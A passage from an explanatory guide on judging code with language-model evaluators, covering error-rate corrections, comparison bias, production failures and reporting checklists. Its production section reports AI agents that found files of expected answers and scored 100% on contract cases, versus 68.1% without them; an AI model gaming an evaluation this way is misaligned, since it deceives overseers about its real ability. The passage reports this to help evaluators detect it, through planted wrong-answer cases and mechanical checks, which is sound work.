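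A weighted total is less misleading when it compares only programs that pass the tests, but the weights still reflect the priorities of whoever chose them. A project can instead set minimum standards, such as a time limit and no serious linter warnings, and rank the programs that meet them by readability. If it uses a weighted total, it should try several plausible sets of weights to see whether the top-ranked program changes.

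### Correcting for the judge's errors

Sometimes an evaluator can test only a small sample and has to use the judge to estimate how many of the other programs are correct. The share the judge accepts is a biased estimate, but an evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct it. Let r be the share of correct programs it accepts, s the share of wrong programs it rejects, and t the true share of correct programs. The share it accepts overall, q, is made up of correct programs it accepts and wrong ones it fails to reject:

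q = r × t + (1 − s) × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives:

t = (q + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, together with a confidence interval.

GPT-4-turbo, in Crupi and colleagues' Java tests, had an r of 0.72 and an s of 0.50. If it accepts 61% of a new batch, the estimate is:

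t = (0.61 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.22 = 0.50

The small denominator magnifies every error. If the judge accepts 63% of the programs instead of 61%, the estimate rises by nine points, to 59%. If it accepts 45%, the estimate is −23%, which is impossible and suggests that the error rates don't apply to this batch.

The values of r and s are estimates too. If they are measured on 100 correct and 100 wrong programs, and q on 500 new ones, the 95% confidence interval around the estimate of 50% is roughly plus or minus 36 points, which makes the estimate almost useless. With a judge that accepts 95% of correct programs and rejects 90% of wrong ones, the margin is about 7 points.

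If the 200 labelled programs were a random sample of the batch, the share of them that were correct would also have a margin of about 7 points, without any judge. A weak judge may therefore add very little. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes an alternative, PPI++, that starts from the labelled programs:

estimate = share correct in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted in the new programs − share accepted in the labelled sample)

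The method chooses λ to reduce the variance, so a judge whose verdicts have little to do with correctness gets a λ near zero.

An evaluator can calculate the interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimator by simulation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from reviewers of scientific papers were similar, with an r of 0.87 and an s of 0.97 on 164 labelled pairs. The study recalculated each estimate 10,000 times, randomly redrawing the papers, r and s each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. It redrew whole papers because pairs from the same paper aren't independent. For code, an evaluator would redraw whole programming problems for the same reason.

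The correction can make a comparison between systems less accurate when the judge's error rates differ between them. For example, two models, X and Y, might each be correct half the time. On X's programs, the judge has the rates above and accepts 61%. Y makes subtler mistakes, so the judge rejects only 40% of its wrong programs and accepts 66% of its programs overall. Correcting both scores with X's rates gives estimates of 50% correct for X and 73% for Y, which widens a false gap of five points to 23.

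*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that this bias depends on the difference between the two groups' errors, so high accuracy over both groups combined doesn't prevent it. Reusing one set of error rates assumes the judge errs at the same rates on every model's code. Jiang and colleagues' results are evidence against this assumption, since judges' accuracy depended heavily on which model wrote the code. Each model in a comparison therefore needs its own labelled sample.

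The formula also applies to a judge that looks for defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) discusses a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the problems. If such a judge raised no false alarms and flagged 10% of cases, the true defect rate would be about 50%. If it flagged almost none, that would be weak evidence about the true rate.

### Failures in production

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven ways evaluation went wrong over several months of production use. A model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise AI agents' scores or to bring a judge's scores closer to reference scores. Most of the work concerned contracts, but in one of the ten evaluations a judge scored the quality of 54 software directories from 1 to 5.

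The judge was lenient about serious faults in tidy code. It praised one service's conventional names and gave it 4 for robustness, although the service never released memory and would eventually crash. A human expert gave the service 1. The judge also gave 4 to a library that contained live passwords and silently discarded errors, and described the library's error handling as defensive. Other steps in the procedure could have caught some of these faults, because a long test run shows memory use growing and scanning tools can find many passwords.

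Four revisions of the rubric and instructions did not improve the judge's exact agreement with the reference scores. Having the judge write its reasons before the score, with the rubric unchanged, raised that agreement from 23 directories (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%). The gain is only five directories, and the original prompt had matched 25, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the change takes almost no effort, AWS also recommends it, and it is consistent with Jin and Chen's results with judges that gave a verdict first.

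Engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match the engineers scored the other 39, so part of this agreement is between two models. One prompt tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of the scores for those directories but only 51.9% of the scores for all 54, which implies about 41% for the remaining 39.

Other failures came from the software around the judge. One rewrite replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's answers no longer contained scores. The program that read them silently entered 3 for every criterion. These 3s were closer on average to the reference scores than the judge's own scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken prompt as the best. Leaving missing scores blank and counting them would have exposed the problem.

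In a contract evaluation, agents found files containing the expected answers and scored 100% on 47 cases. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%. The perfect score was suspicious because the expected answer to one case was wrong, and no honest analysis would have produced it. Wahi now plants such cases. A code benchmark could include a test whose expected output contradicts the specification, without requiring programs to pass it. A program that does pass it was probably written with knowledge of the tests.

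Wahi's current system applies something like a pass rule to changes in its own prompts, so the judge's approval can't overrule a mechanical check that rejects a change. In about fifty rounds, the checks blocked or reversed 13 changes, six of them because the pass rate had dropped. The figures don't show how many good changes the checks blocked.

### What to report

Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, provide a checklist of 45 questions for anyone using a language-model judge. It has five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final judge and prompt, and the evaluation of the judge. For code, the most useful questions include:

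- What do the criteria miss?
- Did the test set include hard cases?
- Which models and prompts did the evaluator try, and when did the tuning stop?
- Which version of the model was the judge, and on what date?
- How does the final score combine the parts?
- Are there results for each part as well as the total?
- What harm could a wrong result cause?

The checklist covers judges of all kinds, so a report on code should also explain where the tests came from, how the evaluator checked them, and whether the judge saw any execution results. It should also give the judge's acceptance rates for passing and failing programs separately for each model, with the number of programs behind each rate. Readers can then recalculate the correction and see whether a difference between two models is larger than its margin of error.
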